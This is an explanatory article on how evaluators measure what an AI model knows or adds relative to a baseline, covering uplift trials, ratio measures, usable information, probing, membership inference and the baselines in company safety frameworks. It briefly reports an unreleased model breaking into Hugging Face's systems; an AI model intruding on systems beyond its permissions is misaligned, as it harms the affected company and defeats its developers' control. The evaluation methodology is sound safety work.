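# Measuring what an AI model knows relative to a reference

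## What it means to know more than a reference

People who test AI models usually compare what a model knows with what something else knows or can provide, such as a search engine, last year's model, a rival company's model, a trained scientist, or a copy of the same model trained without certain data. The baseline is whatever they compare the model with, and a reference model is a baseline that is itself an AI model.

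Developers use these comparisons to decide whether a new model needs stronger safeguards before release, and auditors use them to check whether a model has lost knowledge that its developer tried to remove. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) notes that the European Union now requires evaluations of the most capable models, and that New York and California require public reporting of safety evaluations. Most of the attention goes to biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, where people worry that a model could give someone an ability they could not have got elsewhere.

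### What counts as knowing

Testers mostly infer what a model knows from behaviour. Sometimes they ask the model a fixed list of questions with known answers (a benchmark) and count its correct answers. Sometimes they ask it to explain something, such as why an experiment failed, and a specialist or another model grades the explanation. Sometimes they give a person access to the model, watch that person attempt a task, and score the person's performance.

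A model can clearly know more than the internet when it comes to answering questions without being proven better at helping people get something done. For biological risk, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes gains in access to information so large that the tests are saturated, meaning that scores are too high to distinguish one model from another. Gains in design work are substantial, but gains across the whole chain of steps from idea to working result are low and uncertain, and they do not rise steadily from one model to the next.

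Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, want testers to focus less on whether a model ever produces dangerous text and more on whether it increases what people can do. They recommend testing at least three conditions on the same tasks: people with ordinary tools, the model alone, and people with the model. The model-only condition is easy to skip, but it helps explain how people are using the model. If the model alone does as well as people who have it, the people may just be passing on its output. If it does much better alone, they aren't making full use of it, perhaps because they don't know what to ask or can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

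This kind of help is usually called uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with a model than with the baseline alone. Paskov and colleagues call the term "human uplift study" a misnomer, since some of these studies find that access to AI does not improve performance. The word is also used in different ways. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that a RAND paper counts any gain in human performance, while the UK AI Safety Institute focuses on bad actors and real-world harm, and OpenAI sometimes uses the word for changes between model versions, with no humans involved. Anyone who reads "no significant uplift" in a company's report should check which people or models the claim is about.

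### Why evaluators compare

Absolute risk is the total risk a model poses, and marginal risk is the risk it adds beyond the baseline.

Older industries often use absolute limits on risk. US aviation guidance allows failures that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* by Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026). British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Engineers can work to such numbers because they have long records of how often components fail. AI developers have no comparable record, and their estimates are still mostly qualitative or rely on expert opinion, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an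 association of large AI companies. The underlying reasons, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), are that catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context, and that there is little empirical evidence about them. *MARIA* (2025), a framework for assessing AI systems where nobody has the right answers to check against, calls absolute thresholds "rarely workable in practice".

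A difference is something a tester can observe. Think of the yearly harm from some kind of attack as the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage when it does. Nobody knows the number of attempts. But if a model changes only the chance of success, then attempts and damage are the same on both sides of the comparison, and the tester can leave them out and measure success with and without the model. (The "if" deserves some suspicion. A model that makes a thing easier may also tempt more people to try it.)

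In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) applied this reasoning to the debate over open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. Some researchers had shown that such models could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens. Others replied that the same information was already on the public internet. Both were right, but they disagreed about the danger because only the second group subtracted what people could already find without the model. Kapoor and colleagues therefore asked analysts to describe the existing risk and defences before claiming that a model adds to the risk. They applied this standard to seven earlier misuse analyses and found that six, though not necessarily wrong, were too incomplete to show an increase in risk.

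Measuring how much risk a model adds to a reference doesn't settle how much total risk is tolerable. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) argues that companies or regulators must decide this first, because many small increases can add up to a large one. Some risks also have no baseline to subtract. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses historical rates and case studies to estimate the risk without language models, then adds the model's contribution. This works for cyberattacks, which people carried out long before chatbots, but it has no obvious starting point for scenarios in which humans lose control of an AI system, since there is no earlier record of such losses without AI.

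### Where the comparison comes up

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or a law requires that a model have stronger safeguards or be withheld. An evaluator applying a threshold needs to know what people can already do without the model, because a model that helps them no more than a library does gives little reason to add safeguards.

In an uplift study, the researcher typically assigns people at random to work with or without the model. Those without it form the control arm, which has only the baseline. The researcher uses the control arm to estimate how the people with the model would have done without it. Randomization makes the two groups alike on average, so a difference between them larger than chance would produce comes from access to the model.

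Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer holds particular knowledge, either because someone has asked for personal data to be deleted or because the material is hazardous. The data to be forgotten are called the forget set, and the rest, which the model should keep, are called the retain set. The auditor asks what the model would know if it had never seen the forget set. It would usually still get some answers right, since a model that has never read a person's file may guess their nationality from their surname. The natural baseline is therefore a model retrained without the forget set, because its guesses show how much a model can get right without the deleted data. A low score after unlearning is weak evidence by itself that the knowledge is gone, because an attacker may be able to retrieve knowledge that ordinary testing no longer finds, as McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues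 (2025) warn in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities.

### One model, two verdicts

Suppose a laboratory recruits novices, people with little or no training in the field, and gives them a harmless task that stands in for a dangerous one. With the internet alone, 10% succeed. With an older model 15% do, and with a new model 20%. (The numbers are invented.)

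The new model adds 10 percentage points over the internet and 5 over the older model. If the developer has promised stronger safeguards for any gain above 8 points, the new model needs them under the first baseline but not the second, even though every participant did the same thing in both cases. Expressed as ratios, the gains are a doubling over the internet and an increase of a third over the older model.

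The choice of baseline also changes how large the trial must be. With 100 novices in each group, the 10-point gap over the internet has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0 to 20 points. The interval for the 5-point gap over the older model is about −6 to 16, so the data are also consistent with the new model being somewhat less helpful than the old one. The laboratory would need about 200 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the 10-point gap at the 5% significance level, and about 900 per group for the 5-point gap. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 uplift studies with the people who ran them, and the median study had 110 participants. If a trial of that size finds no significant difference from the previous model, that is only weak evidence that the new model is no more helpful.

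The 20% figure is the success rate on a substitute task among people who agreed to take part, not the absolute risk of a catastrophe. To estimate that risk, an analyst would also need to know how many people would attempt the real task, which steps the substitute leaves out and what defences they would face.

### What to settle beforehand

A tester who picks the baseline after seeing these results can get whichever verdict they prefer. They could do the same with four other choices, and should make all of them before collecting data.

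The result depends partly on who is tested. A new model might add 10 points to novices' success rate but nothing to that of experts, who might succeed 60% of the time with or without it. Someone who has used AI tools daily for two years will also get more out of a model than someone who has not. Most of the studies that Paskov and colleagues covered recruited convenience samples through partner organisations, social media or direct outreach. Applying results from such volunteers to the people a threshold is meant to stop requires some justification.

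The tasks need the same care. Testers can't ask anyone to build a weapon, so they use substitute tasks, and Vaccaro and colleagues want evidence that success on a substitute predicts success on closely related tasks before anyone relies on the substitute. When humans are the baseline, they should take the same test as the model, but McCaslin and colleagues note that testers sometimes shorten the human version to save money.

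The comparison also depends on elicitation, which is the work of getting a model to show its full ability through better prompts, more computing time, added tools or further training. The difference between what a model could do and what the test drew out of it is called the elicitation gap. If testers barely try to prompt the model, it looks safer than it is. Humans need elicitation too, because a bored, badly paid expert with no reference books sets a low baseline that makes the model look more dangerous than it is. McCaslin and colleagues therefore ask for details on both sides, including how long the humans had, what resources they could use and what motivated them to do well.

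Methodologists also disagree about what size of difference counts. Vaccaro and colleagues hold that missing a dangerous effect is worse than raising a false alarm. They would make each study large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety, and they give a fivefold improvement as an example. The doubling in the example above would be well below that threshold. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a strict significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, to limit false positives in a young field. That level is sensible for a claim that AI makes people more productive, but in a hazard test it makes a real danger easier to miss unless the study is also larger. The priorities of Vaccaro and colleagues fit hazard tests better.

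Under the same guidelines, the finished claim should fit into one sentence. For the invented trial, it would read: "Among novices attempting this task, access to the new model raised the success rate by an estimated 10 points (95% interval 0 to 20) compared with the internet alone, over the study period." A claim that doesn't fit this form usually goes beyond the evidence.

### The main types of baseline

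An *earlier date* means the world as it stood at some past point, for instance with the tools available in 2023. This baseline is fixed, whereas a moving baseline includes the strongest AI models available at the time of the test. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* documents that developers disagree about which of the two to use and are often unclear about which one they are using. An earlier date is hard to recreate because people who now use AI every day cannot go back to working as they did before.

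A *search engine*, or the internet generally, is the classic control arm, and it addresses the common-sense objection that anyone could have looked the information up. This control has become harder to define, since search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results and researchers have to decide whether to block them.

A company's *own previous model* is a convenient reference because the company can run the same tests on both models under the same conditions. But the comparison measures only the change since that model. McCaslin and colleagues warn of a "ratcheting" effect, in which reference models become more capable over time and the comparison misses a level of ability that is worrying in itself.

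If the reference is a *competitor's model*, the company also has to judge a system it did not build, often from published scores that may come from different methods. Williams and colleagues find this practice odd compared with other industries. An airline could hardly persuade its regulator to relax safety measures by arguing that a competitor had caused more deaths. European transport rules do compare new systems with existing ones, but they require a new system to be at least as safe as the state of the art. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points to another problem with open-weight models, which is that a company can withdraw a model it runs on its own servers but can't recall weights the public has downloaded, so each open release permanently raises this kind of baseline.

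Human experts are a more stable reference than any model, and McCaslin and colleagues often find them the most informative comparison for chemical and biological tests. But a virologist may be a novice at the chemistry half of an exam, so the meaning of a score "above expert level" depends on which experts answered which questions. The comparison is also no longer very informative on tests where models surpassed the experts some time ago.

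In unlearning audits, the reference is a *retrained model* that has never seen the forget set, and the goal is for the unlearned model to match its performance on that set. If the unlearned model does better, some of the knowledge has survived. If it does much worse, the developer may have taught it to avoid the subject, which the retrained model would not have learned to do.

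## Formulas for relative knowledge, and where they disagree

In the invented trial above, the new model raised novices' success rate from 10% to 20%, a gain of 10 percentage points and also a doubling. For a single trial, it hardly matters which of these an evaluator reports, as long as readers can see both rates. The choice matters more when comparing several tasks, because the task with the largest gain in percentage points may not be the one with the largest ratio.

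### Comparing two success rates

Let p₀ be the success rate with the baseline and p₁ the success rate with the model. The *difference in success rate* is p₁ − p₀. The *risk ratio* is p₁ ÷ p₀, where "risk", a term from medicine, means the chance of success. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The *odds ratio* is the odds with the model divided by the odds with the baseline, or [p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀)].

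| Task | Baseline | With the model | Difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 3% | 2 points | 3 | 3.06 |
| B | 40% | 60% | 20 points | 1.5 | 2.25 |

The model raises the success rate by ten times as many percentage points on task B as on task A, but the ratios are higher for A. If 1,000 people attempted each task, the model would add about 20 successes on A and 200 on B, so the difference in success rates is the closest of these measures to a count of harm. The risk ratio can be used without knowing how many people attempt the task, as long as the model doesn't change that number.

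An analyst who wants to apply a trial's result to a harder, real task has to assume that one of these numbers stays constant, and the trial can't show which assumption is right. Suppose the trial used task B, and only 0.1% of people would succeed at the real task without the model. A constant risk ratio predicts that 0.15% would succeed with the model, a constant odds ratio predicts 0.22%, and a constant difference predicts 20.1%.

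Risk ratios also have a ceiling. If 40% of people succeed without the model, the ratio can't go above 2.5. The ratio depends on whether the evaluator counts successes or failures. A rise in the success rate from 90% to 99% multiplies successes by only 1.1 but cuts failures tenfold. The odds change by a factor of 11 either way, but readers easily mistake an odds ratio for a risk ratio. At task B, a reader who did so would think the success rate had more than doubled when it had risen by half.

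For tasks that most people finish eventually, testers can measure *time saved*, either in hours (T₀ − T₁) or as a share (1 − T₁ ÷ T₀). The result can be misleading if they average only over people who finish. Suppose two of ten people finish without the model, in 4 hours each. Of ten equally able people with the model, two finish in 3 hours, and four who would otherwise have failed finish in 8. The average finishing time rises from 4 hours to 6.3, although the model helped all six. Testers can avoid this by counting how many people finish before a deadline, or by using statistical methods that keep the unfinished attempts in the data.

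### Small gains over several steps

A dangerous project usually has several steps, all of which have to succeed. A novice with a 50% chance at each of five independent steps has a 3.1% chance (0.5⁵) of completing all five. If a model raises the chance at each step to 60%, the overall chance rises to 7.8%. The risk ratio grows from 1.2 at each step to about 2.5 for the whole project, while the difference shrinks from 10 percentage points to less than 5.

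The overall gain depends heavily on whether success at each step is independent of success at the others. If the same people pass every step, and the model adds a tenth of the participants to that group, the overall rate rises from 50% to 60% and the gains don't compound. Real cases probably fall between full independence and this complete overlap. The model may also help with only some of the steps. A ratio of 1.2 at three of the five steps compounds to about 1.7.

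Testers can avoid guessing by testing the whole chain. The Frontier Model Forum describes a threat simulation in which novices attempt the core sequence of steps with and without a model, and testers measure how much more often they succeed with it. In this example, even though few people complete the chain, detecting a rise from 3.1% to 7.8% takes about 370 people per group (at 80% power), about as many as detecting a rise from 50% to 60% at a single step. Most uplift studies so far have been much smaller.

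### A proposed standard for harmful uplift

Vaccaro and colleagues want the field to adopt one main measure, the harmful capability uplift ratio. It is U = HAI ÷ H, the performance of people with AI divided by the performance of people alone. A value of 1 means the model made no difference. They prefer a ratio because non-specialists can understand it and because it has no units, so researchers can compare results across tasks.

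The argument fails for quality scores on subjective scales, although it is meant to cover them, because U depends on how the grades are numbered. Suppose graders mark plans from 1 to 5, and the average is 2 without the model and 4 with it, so U is 4/2 = 2. If the graders had numbered the same five grades from 0 to 4, the averages would be 1 and 3, and U would be 3/1 = 3.

When nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues call this a "novel-capability flag" and say it should trigger the highest level of scrutiny. That makes sense for a large trial, but one of the studies they list had only 10 people per condition. If none of 10 people succeeds without the model, the true success rate without it could still be as high as 26% (a one-sided 95% bound). A single lucky success in the group with the model would then raise the flag.

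Their example of an effect large enough to matter is a fivefold gain, but U cannot reach 5 where more than 20% of people succeed unaided. A threshold also has to specify whether it applies to a step or to the whole project, because a ratio of 1.38 per step multiplies to 5 over five independent steps. The ratios in their review of past studies run from 0.94 to 2.5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has ratios of 2.1 and 1.5 on the same type of written planning task, and 1.32 on another, so U evidently depends on the trial as well as on the model.

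Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a second ratio, S = HAI ÷ max(H, AI), to measure whether people and the model do better together than either does alone. If people alone (H) score 10%, the model alone (AI) scores 40% and people with the model (HAI) score 30%, then U is 3 but S is 0.75. Using the model triples these people's score, but they would score higher still if they left the task to the model.

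When a study finds no significant gain, one recommendation is to run an equivalence test. Researchers choose in advance the largest gain they would consider unimportant, then check whether the data rule out a larger gain.

Other parts of the proposal are less developed. To check whether a harmless substitute resembles the dangerous task, Vaccaro and colleagues would score both on 18 features, such as the expertise and tools required. In their worked example, a similarity of 0.78 gives an 88% chance that the substitute is valid. But they chose the parameters for illustration, and with those parameters a substitute with no similarity would still have a 68% chance. Their standard of validity is also inconsistent. In the main text, a substitute must explain more than 25% of the variance, which requires a correlation above 0.5, but in the appendix a correlation of 0.25 is enough, which explains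 about 6%. They also hope to predict U for new models from benchmark scores and use human trials only for spot checks. Their review contains only nine ratios, from five studies, which is very little data for fitting such a prediction.

### Equal scores with different knowledge

All these formulas compare totals, which can hide new knowledge. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, but only 40 of those questions are the same. The difference is zero and the ratio is 1, yet each model correctly answers 20 questions that the other gets wrong. Someone with access to both could answer 80 correctly if they knew which model to trust on each question.

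So a new model that scores the same as its predecessor on a hazard test may still have learned 20 things its predecessor did not know. Some of those 20 will be due to chance, because models guess and often give different answers on different runs. Testers should therefore run each model several times to measure how often its answers change, and also allow for the sampling error from using a limited set of questions.

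### Usable information

In information theory, the classical measure of what one source adds to another is Shannon's mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X). H(Y) is the uncertainty about some fact Y, in bits, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing a message X. The formula assumes a reader with unlimited computing power, who could always break a code, so by this measure an encrypted message contains as much information as the plain text.

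Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced the unlimited reader with a limited one. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose the set of prediction rules that the reader can use. Xu and colleagues call it the predictive family, V. It must allow the reader to ignore the message.
2. Find the rule in V that best predicts Y without the message. Its average surprise is Hᵥ(Y), where surprise means −log₂ of the probability that the rule gave to the true answer.
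3. Find the rule in V that best predicts Y with the message. Its average surprise is Hᵥ(Y | X).
4. Subtract. The usable information is Iᵥ(X → Y) = Hᵥ(Y) − Hᵥ(Y | X).

If an opponent has two equally likely plans, the reader starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. After reading the plain text, the reader gives the true plan a probability of 90%, which leaves 0.15 bits of surprise, so the message has supplied 0.85 usable bits. After reading the encrypted version, the reader still gives the true plan a probability of 50%, so that version supplies none. Decrypting the message therefore creates usable information, which is impossible under Shannon's measure. If V contains every possible rule, the two measures are the same.

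This helps answer the objection that whatever a model can explain is already on the internet. A technical paper and a model's explanation of it may hold the same usable information for an expert, while a novice may be able to use only the explanation. But the theory provides no way to specify a novice's V, so in practice researchers have to give novices the material and watch what they do with it.

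When V is a set of computer models, researchers can estimate usable information from examples. Xu and colleagues proved an upper limit on the estimation error. For typical sets of models, this limit halves when the number of examples quadruples, but richer sets need more data. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) gives a version for single cases, which subtracts the surprise with the input from the surprise without it. The result can be negative, which means the model would have predicted better without the input.

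### Measuring only what the baseline lacks

The two models that each scored 60 have a close parallel in research on the inner workings of language models. Researchers there train a probe, a small classifier that tries to read some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's internal activations. To find out what the model adds, they used to probe a simple baseline as well and subtract:

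Perf(model) − Perf(baseline)

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, explained why this can fail. Take a baseline that contains only the identity of each word. That is enough to settle the part of speech of most words. Now imagine activations that contain the part of speech only for the remaining, ambiguous words. Everything in them is new, but they score below the baseline, and subtraction gives a negative number. Hewitt and colleagues instead trained one probe on the baseline and the activations together, and another on the baseline alone:

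Perf(baseline and model together) − Perf(baseline)

The score no longer drops when the activations lack information that the baseline already has. In terms of usable information, it estimates Hᵥ(Y | B) − Hᵥ(Y | B, model), where B is the baseline. For the two models that each scored 60, the same approach would give up to 20 points instead of zero.

Hewitt and colleagues tested ELMo, an early language model with two layers that take context into account. By subtraction, the first layer held 0.20 bits about parts of speech beyond the baseline and the second held 0.16. By the conditional method, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20, so the apparent loss between the layers was about half as large. In RoBERTa, a later model with twelve such layers, part-of-speech information that the baseline lacked lasted into much deeper layers by the conditional method than by subtraction. For sentiment, the two methods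 showed the same pattern.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses the same conditional quantity to compare one representation with another. It also notes that activations can hold a lot of information about a fact in a form too tangled for a simple probe to use much of it. A failed probe is therefore poor evidence that a model has lost a piece of knowledge.

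### Comparing the probabilities two models give a text

A language model gives a probability to any piece of text, so evaluators can compare two models without asking them any questions. The *difference in log-likelihood* for a text x is

log₂ p(x | model) − log₂ p(x | reference)

If a text takes 100 bits to encode using the reference model's predictions and 70 bits using the tested model's, the tested model's relative knowledge of that text is 30 bits. Models divide text into tokens (words or parts of words) in different ways, so a fair comparison uses the total bits for the whole text rather than the bits per token.

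*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to separate memorized text from text that a model can work out. A model asked for 2¹⁰⁰ may print the right digits because they were in its training data or because it can multiply. A good reference model that was not trained on the example would also give those digits a high probability, so subtracting its score removes the part that comes from general skill. The paper counts a text as zero when the tested model does worse than the reference, so losses on some texts don't cancel gains on others and hide new knowledge in the total. If a model gains 30 bits on one text and loses 30 on another, a plain sum gives zero, while the paper's formula gives 30.

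Random sequences contain no patterns to learn, so every bit a model saves in encoding them must come from memorization. Small models trained on such sequences stored about 3.6 bits per parameter and then stopped gaining. With ordinary text, the measured memorization depended on the reference model, so the number of bits a model knows is undefined until the reference is specified. Measured against a stronger model with the best predictions available, a small model's memorization rose as its training set grew, then fell because the small model began to predict worse on average than the reference.

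A model's loss is its negative log-likelihood averaged over a large body of text. Some AI companies now use loss to compare base models, which have had only their first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ a lot in how much they help people.

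### Was this text in the training data?

Researchers use a similar subtraction for membership inference, which means working out whether a particular text or record was in a model's training data. A high probability alone proves little, since any model finds a common phrase easy to predict. Watson, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks*, therefore subtracted the average score that reference models trained on similar data gave the same item:

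calibrated score = score from the tested model − average score from reference models

They measured success by AUC, the chance that a random item from the training data scores higher than a random item from outside it, so guessing gives 0.5. On a set of small images, calibrating a score based on loss raised the AUC from 0.68 to 0.73, but on a similar set with more categories, calibrating a confidence score lowered it from 0.85 to 0.71. One cause, according to *Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?* (2024), is that subtraction can sharply raise the scores of items that were never in the training data but that models find fairly hard. Without calibration, many of these items would have scored low and been classified correctly.

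A stronger method, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), uses many reference models, some trained with the item and some without. The tester fits a bell curve to each group's losses on the item, then works out which curve makes the tested model's loss more likely. Auditors of unlearned models build formal tests on the same principle. The main obstacle is the amount of training required. According to *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026), the attack usually requires dozens of reference models, all trained under matching conditions.

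For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. LiRA did better than guessing, but under typical training conditions its AUC stayed below 0.7. Going from 1 reference model to 8 improved the AUC by 13%, but going from 128 to 256 improved it by only 0.2%, so more computing power would not have raised the AUC much. Repetition in training made a larger difference. Training a small model twice on half of the data instead of once on all of it raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.74.

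A test with a respectable score can still be wrong about most of the texts it flags when few of the candidates were in the training data. For example, a test might flag 10% of the texts that were in the training data and 1% of those that were not. If half of the candidates were in the training data, 91% of its flags would be right, but if only 1% were, just 9% would be. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) finds that LiRA's precision falls substantially under realistic conditions like these, and recommends using it to rank items by risk.

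Nobody can train reference models at the scale of today's largest models, so researchers use weaker scores instead. *Excess Separability* (2026) warns that good results with these scores often come from how researchers chose the texts. If the texts from outside the training data are all newer than those inside it, a classifier can tell them apart without querying the model. Combining weak signals over a whole dataset is much easier than deciding whether a single text was in the training data.

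### Putting different tests on one scale

Log-likelihoods require two models to read the same text, and success rates require them to take the same test. Often they haven't. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by borrowing from educational testing, where examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. They assumed that

score = σ(α × (C − D))

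where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates models near that difficulty. The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ) is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

A computer then finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, fewer than a fifth of the possible pairs. The fit still works because the models' benchmarks overlap. If one model took benchmarks 1 and 2 and another took benchmarks 2 and 3, they can be compared through benchmark 2. Only differences in capability affect the fit, so the zero point is arbitrary, and they set it at the difficulty of one older benchmark. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

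The scale has the odds ratio built into it. On any one benchmark, a gap in capability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(α × gap), whatever the starting score. With α equal to 1, a rise from 1% to 3% is a gain of 1.12 units, and a rise from 40% to 60% is a gain of 0.81. Using the scale therefore means accepting that task A in the table above shows the larger gain.

Epoch AI, the group behind most of this work, now publishes a continually updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index, which fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In an example from its *Methodology*, a model that moves from 140 to 150 would go from 39% to 59% on one benchmark and from 25% to 72% on another of equal difficulty, because the second has a steeper slope. An index value means little to most people without such a conversion, and Epoch AI publishes curves that convert index values to expected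 scores.

A single number also leaves out specialization. In Ho and colleagues' data, several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images. A model could improve sharply in one hazardous field while its general score barely changed. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises the more basic objection that no existing measure of AI capability has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement. That seems right for this scale, where the size of a unit depends on the assumed curve. Another curve might fit the scores about as well and keep most of the ranking, but change the gaps between models.

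### Choosing a measure

For trials of people, the difference in success rate is the best main result, with the risk ratio beside it when success is rare. Both need a confidence interval, and the trial report should give the raw rates so that readers can calculate other measures. Odds ratios are convenient when adjusting for differences in participants' experience, but researchers should convert the result back into success rates. Time saved is a useful measure only if nearly everyone finishes the task.

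A capability threshold should be based on the whole task where possible. It should also include a success rate as well as a ratio, because a tripling from 1% calls for a different response than one from 30%. When an evaluator compares models without human participants, the number of hazardous questions that only the new model can answer is more informative than the gap in total scores. A general ability scale is useful for deciding which models to test first, but using it to clear a model assumes that dangerous skills rise in step with other skills.

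In unlearning audits, the log-likelihood difference from retrained models is the most direct measure, since it can detect traces of the deleted data that never change an answer. It requires reference models that match the original in everything except the forget set, and access to the model's probabilities. Conditional probing can add evidence of knowledge that remains in the model but doesn't appear in its output, though only if the chosen probe can extract it.

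## The baselines that company policies and laws use

Someone has to choose a baseline before a difference or ratio can be used to judge a model. For dangerous capabilities, AI companies mostly choose the baseline themselves, in the safety frameworks that set out their capability thresholds. Thirteen organisations had published such a framework by October 2025, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to the risk a model adds beyond that posed by competitors' models.

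The table compares those six. The first three rows draw on OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The rows for Meta, Microsoft and Amazon use those companies' wording from February 2025, which Williams and colleagues reviewed in October 2025.

| Company and version | Baseline for judging what a model can do | Where other companies' models come in |
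|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Tools available in 2021, for novices making known biological or chemical weapons; its own researchers as of 2024, for AI self-improvement | May relax safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | A world with, for example, only the best AI models of 2023, for novel biological or chemical weapons; progress without much help from AI, for automated research | May cite rivals' models as a reason to go ahead, with extra approval if this plays a major role |
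| Google, version 3.1, April 2026 | A world without generative AI, for misuse; historical rates of progress, for AI research | Weighs rivals' abilities and safeguards when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Meta, February 2025 | A world without "this particular model" | Already in the baseline |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Tools and information available now, including open-weight models | Already in the baseline |
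| Amazon, February 2025 | "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search" | Unclear |

### What the baselines contain

OpenAI requires stronger safeguards before releasing a model that gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" with known biological or chemical weapons. That assistance is measured against unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so this baseline includes no modern chatbots, and all the help a modern chatbot gives counts towards the threshold.

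Anthropic has a threshold for models that can stand in for the world-leading specialists, perhaps a few hundred people, whom a well-funded team would "otherwise" need to develop a novel weapon. In a footnote, Anthropic explains "otherwise" with the example of a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. This baseline is fixed, but it includes GPT-4. Including GPT-4 probably matters little for novel weapons, since it couldn't replace a world-leading specialist. It could matter more for novices, but the footnote doesn't cover Anthropic's novice threshold. That threshold is for models that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, and Anthropic doesn't state what it compares that help with.

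Google compares misuse risk with the risk in a hypothetical present "without generative AI", whereas OpenAI's baseline is 2021. Suppose someone publishes a laboratory manual in 2025, and a model gives the same advice. The advice counts as help from the model under OpenAI's baseline, because nobody had the manual in 2021, but not under Google's, because people would have the manual even without generative AI.

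Microsoft has the clearest moving baseline, since it names open-weight models as part of what people can already use. Amazon's baseline would also move if "existing tools" includes other companies' models, but its only example is internet search.

Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning that the catastrophe wouldn't happen without the model. Lawyers call this test "but-for" causation, and it fails when there is more than one sufficient cause. If two companies release models that would each be enough for an attack, the attacker could use either one, so neither model uniquely enables the attack. Williams and colleagues describe the same problem with a worker who develops mesothelioma after jobs at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have caused it. Each mine can argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, but some courts would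 hold all five liable anyway. It isn't clear how Meta applies its test in practice.

Some thresholds have no baseline. OpenAI's highest cybersecurity threshold covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, regardless of what other tools can do. OpenAI first designated a model as having reached this threshold in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026. Such thresholds suit models that act on their own, because there is no person whose success testers could compare with and without the model's help.

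OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements, also mixes baselines. Its lowest tier for biological and chemical weapons covers models that offer "minimal advantage compared to publicly available information or search engines". The next tier repeats the 2021 baseline for novices. Search engines now include AI-written answers, so a model could fit both tiers if it added little to today's search engines but a lot to the tools of 2021.

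The two documents also differ in how severe an outcome has to be. The compliance document sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The Preparedness Framework covers thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. When OpenAI (2026) published the compliance document in May, it described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach.

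That foundation may soon change. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI still applied the existing thresholds to Astra.

### Comparing the speed of research

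Thresholds for automated AI research need a different baseline because the worry is that AI will speed up its own development. Anthropic treats its threshold as crossed if models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a major reason.

Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective computing power (three times the hardware and three times the efficiency), a year at double speed brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) rather than an 18-fold one. The pace has to be twice what Anthropic would have expected without much help from AI, and also twice the fastest sustained pace it observed before AI contributed much.

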